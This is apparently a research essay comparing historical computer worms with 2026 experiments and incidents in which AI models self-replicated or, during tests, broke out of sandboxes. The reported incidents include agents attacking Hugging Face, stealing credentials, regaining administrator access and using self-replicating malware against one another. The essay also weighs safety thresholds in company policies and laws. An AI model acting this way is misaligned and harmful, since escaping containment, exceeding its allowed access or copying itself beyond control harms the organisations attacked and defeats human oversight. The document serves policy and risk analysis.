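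The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore not independent evidence that frontier models tend to escape. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents, but one company's mistake still led to most of the incidents listed. The cases do show that models from three developers would attack real companies when a test did not prevent it.

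### Replicating programs in a shared project

Frontier models have also produced self-replicating programs without being asked to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes a test in which three copies of the same model worked on one piece of software for four hours. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the software in a different programming language and did not mention the other copies.

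The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out and shut down one another's programs, using what Anthropic calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Copies of Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of their conflicts with a truce, sometimes after one copy had won by force. Most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, two older models, were settled by force or never settled.

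The test is weak evidence about worms because Anthropic gives no figures for how far the programs copied themselves, and its examples concern sabotage on a shared machine, not spread across a network. But the test shows that a model can use replicating code to pursue an ordinary goal. The model itself doesn't have to replicate for this to be dangerous, since it could build some of its skill into a simple program that does. WannaCry, for example, spread using an exploit written by NSA specialists, who didn't intend it for that use.

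### What the breaches suggest about capability

The incidents support the view that the most capable models should have the strictest safeguards. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses in real, defended systems, while the laboratory worms mostly faced known weaknesses that researchers had planted, on networks where nobody tried to stop them. No small model is publicly known to have done anything comparable to the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of how many attempts it had.

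But the comparison is not a fair test of ability. Companies give hacking exercises to their newest models, often with safeguards turned off, and then search the records for misbehaviour. Smaller models have been tested this way less often. Anthropic says the models in its first three incidents used only basic techniques, so a weaker model might have managed some of the same break-ins.

Differences in ability also don't explain why some models went further than others. Ability limits what a model can break into, but training and surroundings strongly affect whether it tries. Anthropic rates its internal research model as roughly equal to Mythos 5, yet only the research model stopped on its own, and it continued in most replays. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

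### Control through central hosting

All these models ran on computers that their developers controlled or could cut off, which made them much easier to stop than a worm. OpenAI did not have to find copies on thousands of strangers' machines, and once it understood what was happening, it could end the tests, lock away the model's weights and refuse to run it again. Even so, it took ten days from the alert on 19 July to find the last known version.

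An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in June, and Anthropic could have ended the Opus 4.6 run in January, but neither company understood what its models were doing. Switching a model off also doesn't undo what it has already done. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Hugging Face had to replace the credentials the agents had taken.

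The control that central hosting gives a developer also depends on the weights staying on servers it controls. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though they used it to pursue their test. If agents with similar access copied a model's weights to outside machines and got the model running there, its developer could no longer end the incident alone.

An open-weight model lacks that protection from the start, because no company can withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, people will be able to download models with the capabilities that made this attack serious, and no company will have the control over them that ended it.

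Hosted models can also hinder defenders. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Open weights allowed Hugging Face to investigate without another company's permission, but they would also make a spreading model hard to recall.

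The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. When its sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill, they cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because developers would only have to report incidents that occurred outside structured testing.

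## What the cases show when compared

The rival claim depends on a single program that spreads quickly, acts without people and adapts by itself. The table compares the main cases on these three traits. "By people" in the learning column means programmers revised the program.

| Case | Doubling time | Human direction after release | Learning | Source of the intelligence | What stopped it | Harm |
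|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About an hour (inferred) | None | None | Its author | Administrators, in about two days | $10 million at most, by one estimate |
| Slammer, 2003 | 6 to 10 seconds | None | None | Its author | It ran out of machines, then owners cleaned up | Failures at banks, airlines and an emergency service |
| Conficker, 2008 | Not measured | Author's updates until 2009 | By people | Its author | Volunteers cut most copies off from the author, and numbers fell over years | Fraud |
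| Mirai, 2016 | 76 minutes | Operators chose targets | By people | Its authors and imitators | Arrests ended some botnets, but variants continued | Popular websites and 900,000 routers offline |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 1.2 hours (doubtful) | None known | None | NSA specialists and its makers | A kill switch, after about seven hours | $1 billion to $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Not measured | None known | None | NSA specialists and its makers | It ran out of connected organisations | About $10 billion |
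| Mozi, 2019 | Numbers steady in 2025 | None known since 2023 | None | Its authors | Nothing yet | No estimate |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Not measured | New versions in waves | Probably by people | Its makers | Package removals and cancelled keys, until the next wave | About 400,000 exposed secrets |
| Toronto worm, 2026 (laboratory) | Roughly linear growth | None | During attempts and through shared findings | A small language model and its harness | Researchers, after seven days | None |
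| Palisade's chain, 2026 (laboratory) | Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes | None | During attempts | A small language model and its harness | Researchers, after the third copy | None |
| Household-device test, 2026 (laboratory) | Not measured | None | During attempts, with notes in a separate test | A large model on one server | Researchers | None |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Did not replicate | None | Messages between agents | Frontier models | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Stolen credentials and some private data |
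| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Did not replicate | None | During attempts | Frontier models | The end of the test runs, or the model itself | Unauthorised access to several organisations |

No program in the table combined fast, compounding growth with learning of its own. The worms that doubled within seconds or hours did not learn, and the AI programs that adapted spread only across a few machines that researchers had prepared, or not at all. The combination may still be possible, since researchers published the first results from a complete AI worm only in 2026. For now, anyone arguing that it is possible has to piece together evidence from different programs.

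### Response times

Growing from one machine to 75,000, roughly Slammer's total, takes about 16 doublings. If the doubling rate stayed constant, this would take about 140 seconds at Slammer's early rate of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, and about ten hours at Code Red's rate of one every 37 minutes. Growth on household devices would be far slower. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that each copy would probably take a day or more. At an illustrative three days per doubling, the same growth would take about seven weeks.

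People's responses have varied just as widely. The right-hand column converts each delay into doublings of three days.

| Response | Time it took | Doublings at three days each |
|---|---|---|
| Sites began blocking Slammer | Within an hour | Almost none |
| PyPI removed Mythos 5's package | About an hour | Almost none |
| A researcher activated WannaCry's kill switch | About seven hours | 0.1 |
| Berkeley issued the first alert about the Morris worm | More than eight hours | 0.1 |
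| Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents | About two days | Less than 1 |
| CISA issued its alert on Shai-Hulud | Eight days after disclosure | 3 |
| OpenAI stopped its agents | Nearly eight weeks after the first signs | 18 |
| The Conficker Working Group went public | 12 weeks after the worm appeared | 28 |
| Anthropic found its January break-in | About seven months | 70 |

Slammer had finished spreading before the quickest of these responses could have begun. A program that doubled every three days would leave time for most of them, but OpenAI, the Conficker Working Group and Anthropic all took longer than seven weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic were slow because they did not understand what their models were doing, and the working group was slow because it had to persuade dozens of organisations to cooperate. The speed of the program had little to do with these delays.

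Slow growth is also hard to notice early on. A program that started on one device and doubled every three days would be on only about 650 of the world's billions of devices after four weeks. It would be easiest to stop then, if somebody was looking for it. Internet providers could look for it, and Stanciuc reports that they could also quarantine infected customers.

### Speed in place of intelligence

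Slammer shows that a program with no intelligence can spread faster than people can respond. But speed did not determine how many machines a worm reached or how much harm it did. Slammer was the fastest worm in the table but probably infected fewer machines than the much slower Code Red. ILOVEYOU, which relied on people opening their email, reached far more machines than either in ten days. NotPetya was the costliest because of what it destroyed and where.

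Speed also does not help a program if none of its attempts can get past a barrier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that, in two of the frontier-model cases, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown weakness to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's models already had a connection. A much weaker program might also have got out through a connection that people had left open, but getting out of the closed environment took a model able to find the unknown weakness.

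The Toronto worm's roughly linear growth does not show how an AI worm would grow on a larger network. Halstead and Righetti mention a laboratory test in which WannaCry did not grow exponentially either, perhaps because the test network had only 50 machines. They think WannaCry must have grown exponentially in the real outbreak.

### Autonomy and shutdown

No single place controls every copy of an autonomous worm, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* and Guan and colleagues point out, so the worm can't be shut down from one central point.

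Worms with no central point at which they could be stopped already existed in 1988, which supports the view in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) that the new threat is "less novel than it seems". The Morris worm and Slammer both lacked such a point, and owners still removed them. Among the self-directed worms, only WannaCry had one. One person could halt most of its damage from one place, yet it was one of the two costliest. A worm with a central switch is therefore not necessarily easy to survive.

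Conficker and Mozi lasted longest, more because people neglected the infected machines than because the worms were autonomous. Conficker became less dangerous once its author could no longer send instructions to most copies. A program that could choose its own new goals or targets would not lose its usefulness to an attacker when cut off from instructions, but it would need abilities that neither worm had.

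AI copies may also be less independent than they look. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the new copy received the model directly from the machine that made it. In a minority, the AI downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead, which the researchers had not suggested. If a population of copies relied on public downloads, defenders could monitor the download source and perhaps block it.

The claim that autonomy defeats shutdown is true if shutdown means a single action by a single organisation. If shutdown means reducing the number of copies and keeping it low, most worms in the table don't support the claim, and Mozi supports it only at a small scale.

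### Learning and patching

Guan and colleagues argue that patching has so far been enough to interrupt worms, because each worm could exploit only a fixed set of weaknesses. This is true of any machine whose owner installs the patch, but it overstates the effect on the internet as a whole, where Conficker and Mozi kept finding unpatched machines for years.

Learning could make each patch less effective. If a fixed worm relies on one weakness, present on 10 per cent of machines, it can no longer spread once every owner repairs that weakness. If an adaptive program can use any of ten weaknesses, each present on an independently chosen 10 per cent of machines, about 65 per cent of machines have at least one. Repairing one weakness everywhere reduces that share only to 61 per cent, and owners would have to repair nine of the ten to bring it down to 10 per cent.

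A worm's spread also depends on how quickly owners install patches. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users had installed a patch after around 100 days. Owners have since become quicker. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, owners had patched 80 per cent of servers after 10 days and more than 92 per cent after 23. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of users of common software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. A worm that could exploit each newly disclosed vulnerability within days, as Guan and colleagues fear, would keep finding unpatched machines.

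The experiments support the conclusion that an adaptive worm can survive the loss of any one way in, but they do not show that learning removes the limit. An adaptive program still needs a weakness to exist, and about ten of the Toronto machines survived the week although each had one. Zhou and Freeman measured a gain when copies left notes, but it came at the installation stage. A patch works earlier, by keeping the program off the device, and nobody has measured a comparable gain at that stage.

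### Seventeen major worms

The cases compared here are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often worms cause serious trouble. Halstead and Righetti also give a broader list of 17 major worms, adapted from a 2024 dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer.

| Period | Major worms | Number that damaged data | Machines infected, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 13, including Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Slammer, MyDoom and Sasser | 2 | About 21,000 to 50 million |
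| 2005–2008 | 2: Storm Worm and Conficker | 0 | 1 million to 50 million |
| 2009–2016 | None | – | – |
| 2017 | 2: WannaCry and NotPetya | 2 | About 230,000 and 670,000 |
| 2018–2023 | None | – | – |

Halstead and Righetti credit the decline after 2005 largely to better Windows updates and email filters. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and by 2004 its email filter was blocking more than 90 per cent of spam. Malware also became harder to write. One study they cite estimated that the average effort behind a malicious program rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

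The damage figures behind the list are much less reliable than the infection counts. A worm qualified only if it affected a significant number of companies and a public source claimed it had cost more than $800 million. Many of those sources were news sites, company blogs and consultancies that gave no method and may have benefited from reporting large numbers. The dataset lists damage of $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, each several times the cost of NotPetya. Both Johansmeyer and GovAI's researchers doubt such figures.

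Halstead and Righetti argue that the trend holds despite these doubts because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time. But commentators might have become less willing to publish enormous estimates, in which case fewer worms would have qualified even if outbreaks had stayed just as common. Mirai is also missing from the list despite its size. The decline is therefore convincing for worms that attack well-maintained Windows computers, where the defensive changes and the infection counts both support it, but much less convincing for those that attack routers, cameras and software packages.

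### Is a small language model narrow?

The AI experiments are the only evidence of worms that adapt by themselves, but a critic can object that they do not involve narrow learners. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A small language model that can write code, read error messages and summarise a novel meets that definition. It is a weak generalist, and its success might depend on the general ability that is unnecessary according to the rival claim.

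Improvement over time gives the critic some support. Antoine Casanova-Mazet told Live Science that the trajectory was the "genuinely new" part of Palisade's results. He cited increases across successive frontier models, but the small models improved in a similar way. Qwen3.5-35B took full control of its target in 36 per cent of the runs it did not refuse and never produced a working copy. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, took control in 81 per cent and produced a copy in 13 per cent. The improvement came from better training, not from more copies or more attempts.

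A defender of the rival claim can reply that a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. A model could therefore be far below human level overall and still be good enough at the few tasks that spreading requires, and a good harness further reduces what the model itself has to do.

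Even with that reply, the strict version of the claim lacks support, because no experiment has shown a program with almost no general ability adapting to get past people. The evidence fits a looser version, in which a model far weaker than a person can adapt well enough to spread on poorly defended machines. The looser version is hardly less worrying for safety, since people can already download such models.

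### From disruption to catastrophe

No worm has come close to a global catastrophe. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, roughly 0.01 per cent of the world's economic output in 2017. Even in the most extreme Lloyd's scenario, a worm encrypts about 73 million of the world's two billion computers, or less than 4 per cent. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper bound for the damage a worm could do today. These figures leave out harm to health, but even with it included, no past outbreak would amount to a permanent loss of control.

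Luck partly limited the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that WannaCry's kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Maersk nearly lost all its data to NotPetya, and one crucial backup server in Ghana survived only because of a power cut there shortly before the attack.

Worm creators' choices also limited the harm. NotPetya's creators aimed it at one country, Conficker's author used it only for fraud, and Slammer carried no malicious payload. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer would probably have been far more severe with one. States have reason to hold back because they risk hitting themselves and their allies, and criminals because they fear prison. But such restraint is not dependable. Halstead and Righetti think the creators of about a quarter of the 17 worms may have wanted to cause broad destruction.

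Luck and restraint limited the damage from past worms, so future worms could do more. That does not show that the damage could be permanent. For that to happen, a worm would have to disable things that people could not rebuild, or keep returning faster than people could rebuild them. No case in the record did either on a large scale.

### Copies that fail alike

Identical copies share weaknesses, so one remedy can stop them all. AI copies can try different approaches, which makes a single remedy less likely to stop every copy, but it still could. Every copy of the Toronto worm used the same model. Guan and colleagues say small models tend to lose track of long tasks and retry approaches that have already failed, and more copies of one model would make the same mistakes.

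Defenders can take advantage of this by running the same open-weight model on their own networks and fixing the weaknesses it finds. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm for that purpose. The method would miss some weaknesses, because other models, or the same model with different instructions, might find different ones.

### Offence and defence

AI helps defenders as well as attackers. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to about a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. Claude Mythos later found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years.

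Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to increase the danger for between two weeks and three months after its release, because AI can speed up the writing of both attacks and patches but does less to make owners install the patches. They expect defence to benefit later, when developers can use the same model to find flaws before they sell new software. A serious attack may also push people to improve their security, as the early worms did. Some of the survey's respondents doubted that even a four-month head start would be enough for defenders, who have to protect many systems at once.

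These estimates mostly concern software with an active manufacturer and owners who accept updates. A cheap TV box may have neither, and even if AI wrote a perfect patch for it within minutes, the box would stay vulnerable if the manufacturer never sent the patch out. AI will therefore probably help defenders least on the neglected devices where Mirai and Mozi spread. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicating model to use these same devices.

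## What capability thresholds measure and what they miss

The small replicating model that Zhou and Freeman describe would run on devices that no AI company controls, but most rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes apply to AI companies. Many of these rules rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both included autonomous replication in their first safety policies, and both later gave it less weight.

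### Anthropic's replication threshold

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) named two general sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication". It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards.

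Replication came up at three points on this scale:

- **Level 3:** early signs that a model could replicate in a laboratory, with nobody trying to stop it.
- **Level 4, which was only a guess:** a model that could clearly copy itself, gather resources and escape shutdown indefinitely outside the laboratory, though people could still stop it with a focused effort.
- **Possibly above Level 4:** a system that could survive in the long term against concerted human resistance.

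This scale suits the evidence from worms well because it separates unopposed copying from copying that people cannot stop. The replication experiments of 2024 to 2026 are evidence only about Level 3, since nobody in them tried to stop the copies.

A model reached Level 3 if it passed half of a set of tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. It passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, a cautious rule that Anthropic chose because it thought somebody could easily improve a model that succeeded 10 per cent of the time. But the policy gave only five example tasks, and commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether the threshold referred to those five or to the wider range they represented. Five tasks are a small sample, so a model able to pass 60 per cent of the wider range would have about a 32 per cent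 chance of passing two or fewer of five tasks picked at random, and would then appear to be below the threshold.

In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test further and speed up its preparations, but would no longer automatically apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had used replication as a trigger while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for Level 3 safeguards.

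Anthropic kept the checkpoint in versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its policy, from March and May 2025. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches the checkpoint by completing a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this as a step towards systems that might earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in "hard-to-shut-down operations". The policy had full thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. It listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing but set no threshold for them.

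*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes version 2.0 of the policy for not discussing models copying their own weights to outside machines. It also objects that Anthropic narrowed "containment", which had covered both a model escaping and someone stealing it, to security alone. Both criticisms seem fair, although the critique concedes that containment had hardly dealt with escape at Level 3.

Later results support part of Anthropic's reasoning. RepliBench also allowed ten attempts at each task, and in 2025 the best model scored above 50 per cent on most of its evaluations. The tasks were different, but a leading model would probably have crossed a threshold like the 2023 one in 2025. No self-sustaining population of AI copies is known to have followed. The old threshold would also have changed little at Anthropic, which had activated Level 3 safeguards for some models in May 2025, according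 to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). The safeguards on use mainly addressed the danger of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It said that pre-set levels of ability had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer provide good evidence that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that no company could achieve some safeguards for the most capable models alone. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

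Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, and replication appears only in the change history at the end. Anthropic may still have rules on cyberattacks, because it deals with some legal requirements in a separate compliance framework.

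The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to loss of control. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so it does not cover a worm on a stranger's TV box. For the near future, Anthropic is mainly concerned with AI that works inside AI companies and could influence how they train its successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use.

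The threshold for automated research has also moved away from measuring the abilities of any one model. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing the research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This threshold may be a sensible way to watch for runaway progress at a leading company, but it can't detect a small model that has become able to install itself on a router.

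### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first policy. Its broad Model Autonomy category covered both replication and AI self-improvement. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the document but thought the High threshold for autonomy was too high.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split Model Autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI tests its major models for the ability and must have safeguards ready when one crosses a threshold. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI explained that the threat models for these two were "not yet sufficiently mature". The only response the framework lists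 for replication is to make it a Tracked Category.

OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The right-hand column of the table applies these criteria to an AI program that spreads by itself, using evidence from the worms and the experiments.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A self-spreading AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the ability to severe harm | Probably met, though no worm has done harm on that scale |
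| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly met, since tests of copying exist but none includes active defenders |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Doubtful |
| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker | Doubtful for a fast worm, likelier for one that adapts |
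| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or have no feasible way to remedy | Met by a fast destructive worm, doubtful for slow spread |

On this reading, both kinds of program could fail to qualify. A fast worm does immediate harm, but people could already make one in 2021. A slow program that adapts to unfamiliar devices would be new, but its harm might build up over months, and owners could in principle clean their devices. OpenAI's criteria are reasonable for deciding what deserves the most attention, but they are poorly suited to a danger that grows gradually and that people could fix but don't.

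OpenAI's definition of replication leaves another gap. It covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and causes severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A program that breaks into computers uses hacking, so it would normally come under cybersecurity instead. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity by removing the bottlenecks on large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in practice. The model in the Toronto worm might meet the second description. A program that could get into only the worst-protected household devices might meet neither, and OpenAI does not make clear whether such basic hacking would still exclude it from the definition of replication.

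### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI has a Critical threshold above High. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

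On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold.

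The announcement shows that a threshold can change what a company does within days, but also how much room the company has to interpret it. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but in August 2026 it paused only part of the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that month that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

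The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a capability threshold, wherever it is set, cannot ensure that the safeguards it triggers will work. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High in cybersecurity. Its framework required safeguards against misalignment before such a model could be used internally on a large scale. OpenAI also warned in the framework that a model able to get round sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI had therefore recognised the dangerous ability before July, but its isolation and monitoring then failed.

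### Google DeepMind, the EU and California

Google DeepMind made a similar change to its policy. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added levels for models that might secretly undermine human control.

The EU's code of practice gives replication more attention. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter also lists self-replication among the abilities that can contribute to such risks. But these duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". EU law presumes such risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, although the European Commission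 can also designate a model below that level.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It includes a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or by evading the control of its developer or user. An AI worm could meet this definition. However, the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers also have 15 days to report most incidents, and a program that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold in that time.

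### What training compute leaves out

A simple formula shows how far small models are from these legal triggers. Training a standard language model takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

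Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

operations, about 14 times below the EU's trigger and 140 times below California's. Pan and colleagues used a larger version in their first replication study, with 70 billion parameters. By the same formula it took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is also below both triggers. A developer could train a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that did best among the small ones in Palisade's test, on 62 trillion tokens before reaching even the lower trigger.

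The laws use compute because developers can calculate it before training starts, while tests of ability come later and people can dispute them. Compute is also a reasonable guide to which models are likely to be the most capable at a given time. As training becomes more efficient, however, it becomes a worse guide to whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic cited an estimate that better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient each year, and informally added a further factor of three for improvements made after the main training run. At the first rate, an ability that once required 10^25 operations would require 7.2 × 10^23 after about two and a half years. With both factors, the same drop would take about 15 months.

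Even leading models can stay below the higher trigger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

The European Commission uses 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Lowering the systemic-risk triggers to near that level to include small models would also include a very large number of harmless ones. Their developers would have to do expensive assessments, and regulators would have less time for the few models that mattered.

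### Perplexity as a yardstick

Kaplan was replying to a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on 30 November 2026. They wanted AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

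Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to each token that actually comes next, its perplexity over *n* tokens is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. Unlike most tests of ability, perplexity gives a continuous score and does not depend on how hard testers try to elicit an ability. It would also reflect improvements in algorithms that compute triggers miss.

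Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success or failure at tasks.

His objections are even stronger for replication. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills it needs to copy itself, such as using tools and recovering from errors, without making it better at predicting text. A harness or a set of notes can also help it replicate without changing its perplexity. Zhou and Freeman's small model got better at installation with no change to its weights, so its perplexity on any fixed text stayed the same. A limit designed to restrain AI far more capable than people would also never affect a model with 9 billion parameters. Perplexity may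 help pace the leading companies, but it would be nearly useless for warning of small replicators.

### Setting thresholds against the cases

The policies and laws also define catastrophe at very different levels of damage, and the costliest worms fall between them.

| Economic damage | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Catastrophic risk under SB 53 |
| $1 billion to $4 billion | WannaCry |
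| About $10 billion | NotPetya |
| About $100 billion | GovAI's worst-case version of the 2017 worms |
| $150 billion | GovAI's rough upper bound for a worm today |
| Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm for OpenAI, and catastrophe in Anthropic's 2023 policy |

NotPetya cost ten times California's threshold but only a small fraction of OpenAI's. Even GovAI's worst case falls short of OpenAI's threshold, so a company could accept that AI made such a worm much more likely and still leave it out of its framework. Doing so based on the dollar figures alone would be a mistake, because they are rough and exclude harm to health. OpenAI also counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as severe harm, and a worm that disabled many hospitals at once might cause that many even if its economic damage stayed below the dollar threshold.

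A more basic difficulty is that a replicating program's spread depends on much more than the model's ability. A test like Palisade's estimates only *p* in the growth formula r = c × p − m, but a population grows only if *p* exceeds *m*/*c*.

If each copy of a program tries to spread once a day, the number of copies grows when the success rate exceeds the share of infections removed each day. On machines as neglected as those Conficker infected in 2009, where owners removed perhaps 1 per cent of infections a day, more than 1 per cent of attempts would have to succeed. On devices like those Mozi infected, where infections lasted about two days on average, more than half would have to succeed. If Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent success rate in Palisade's test held outside the laboratory, which it probably would not, the number of copies would double about every two days on the first group of machines,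 and the program would die out on the second. A regulator could not predict which would happen from any single score for the model.

Most companies also set thresholds for their own newest models. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and smaller models when their abilities rise unexpectedly. That scope suits a company deciding whether to release its own product, but in the replication experiments, the programs that ran without a company's servers used small or medium-sized open-weight models, often from developers that have made no such commitments to Californian or European authorities. The Toronto team withheld the name of its model, so outsiders can't check whether its developer tested it for replication before release.

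### Restoring a replication threshold

The simplest response would be to bring back a threshold for replication. The tests have improved a great deal since 2023, and AISI and Palisade have shown how to measure the separate steps and the whole sequence. It is odd that Anthropic's policy mentions replication only as history when the company has published a warning from its own researchers that small models may now be months away from replicating across household devices.

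But simply restoring the old version of the threshold would not help much. Several models would cross it immediately, and a threshold that every new model crosses gives no warning. The main safeguards it would trigger, such as better protection of a company's model weights, would also have no effect on models that people can already download.

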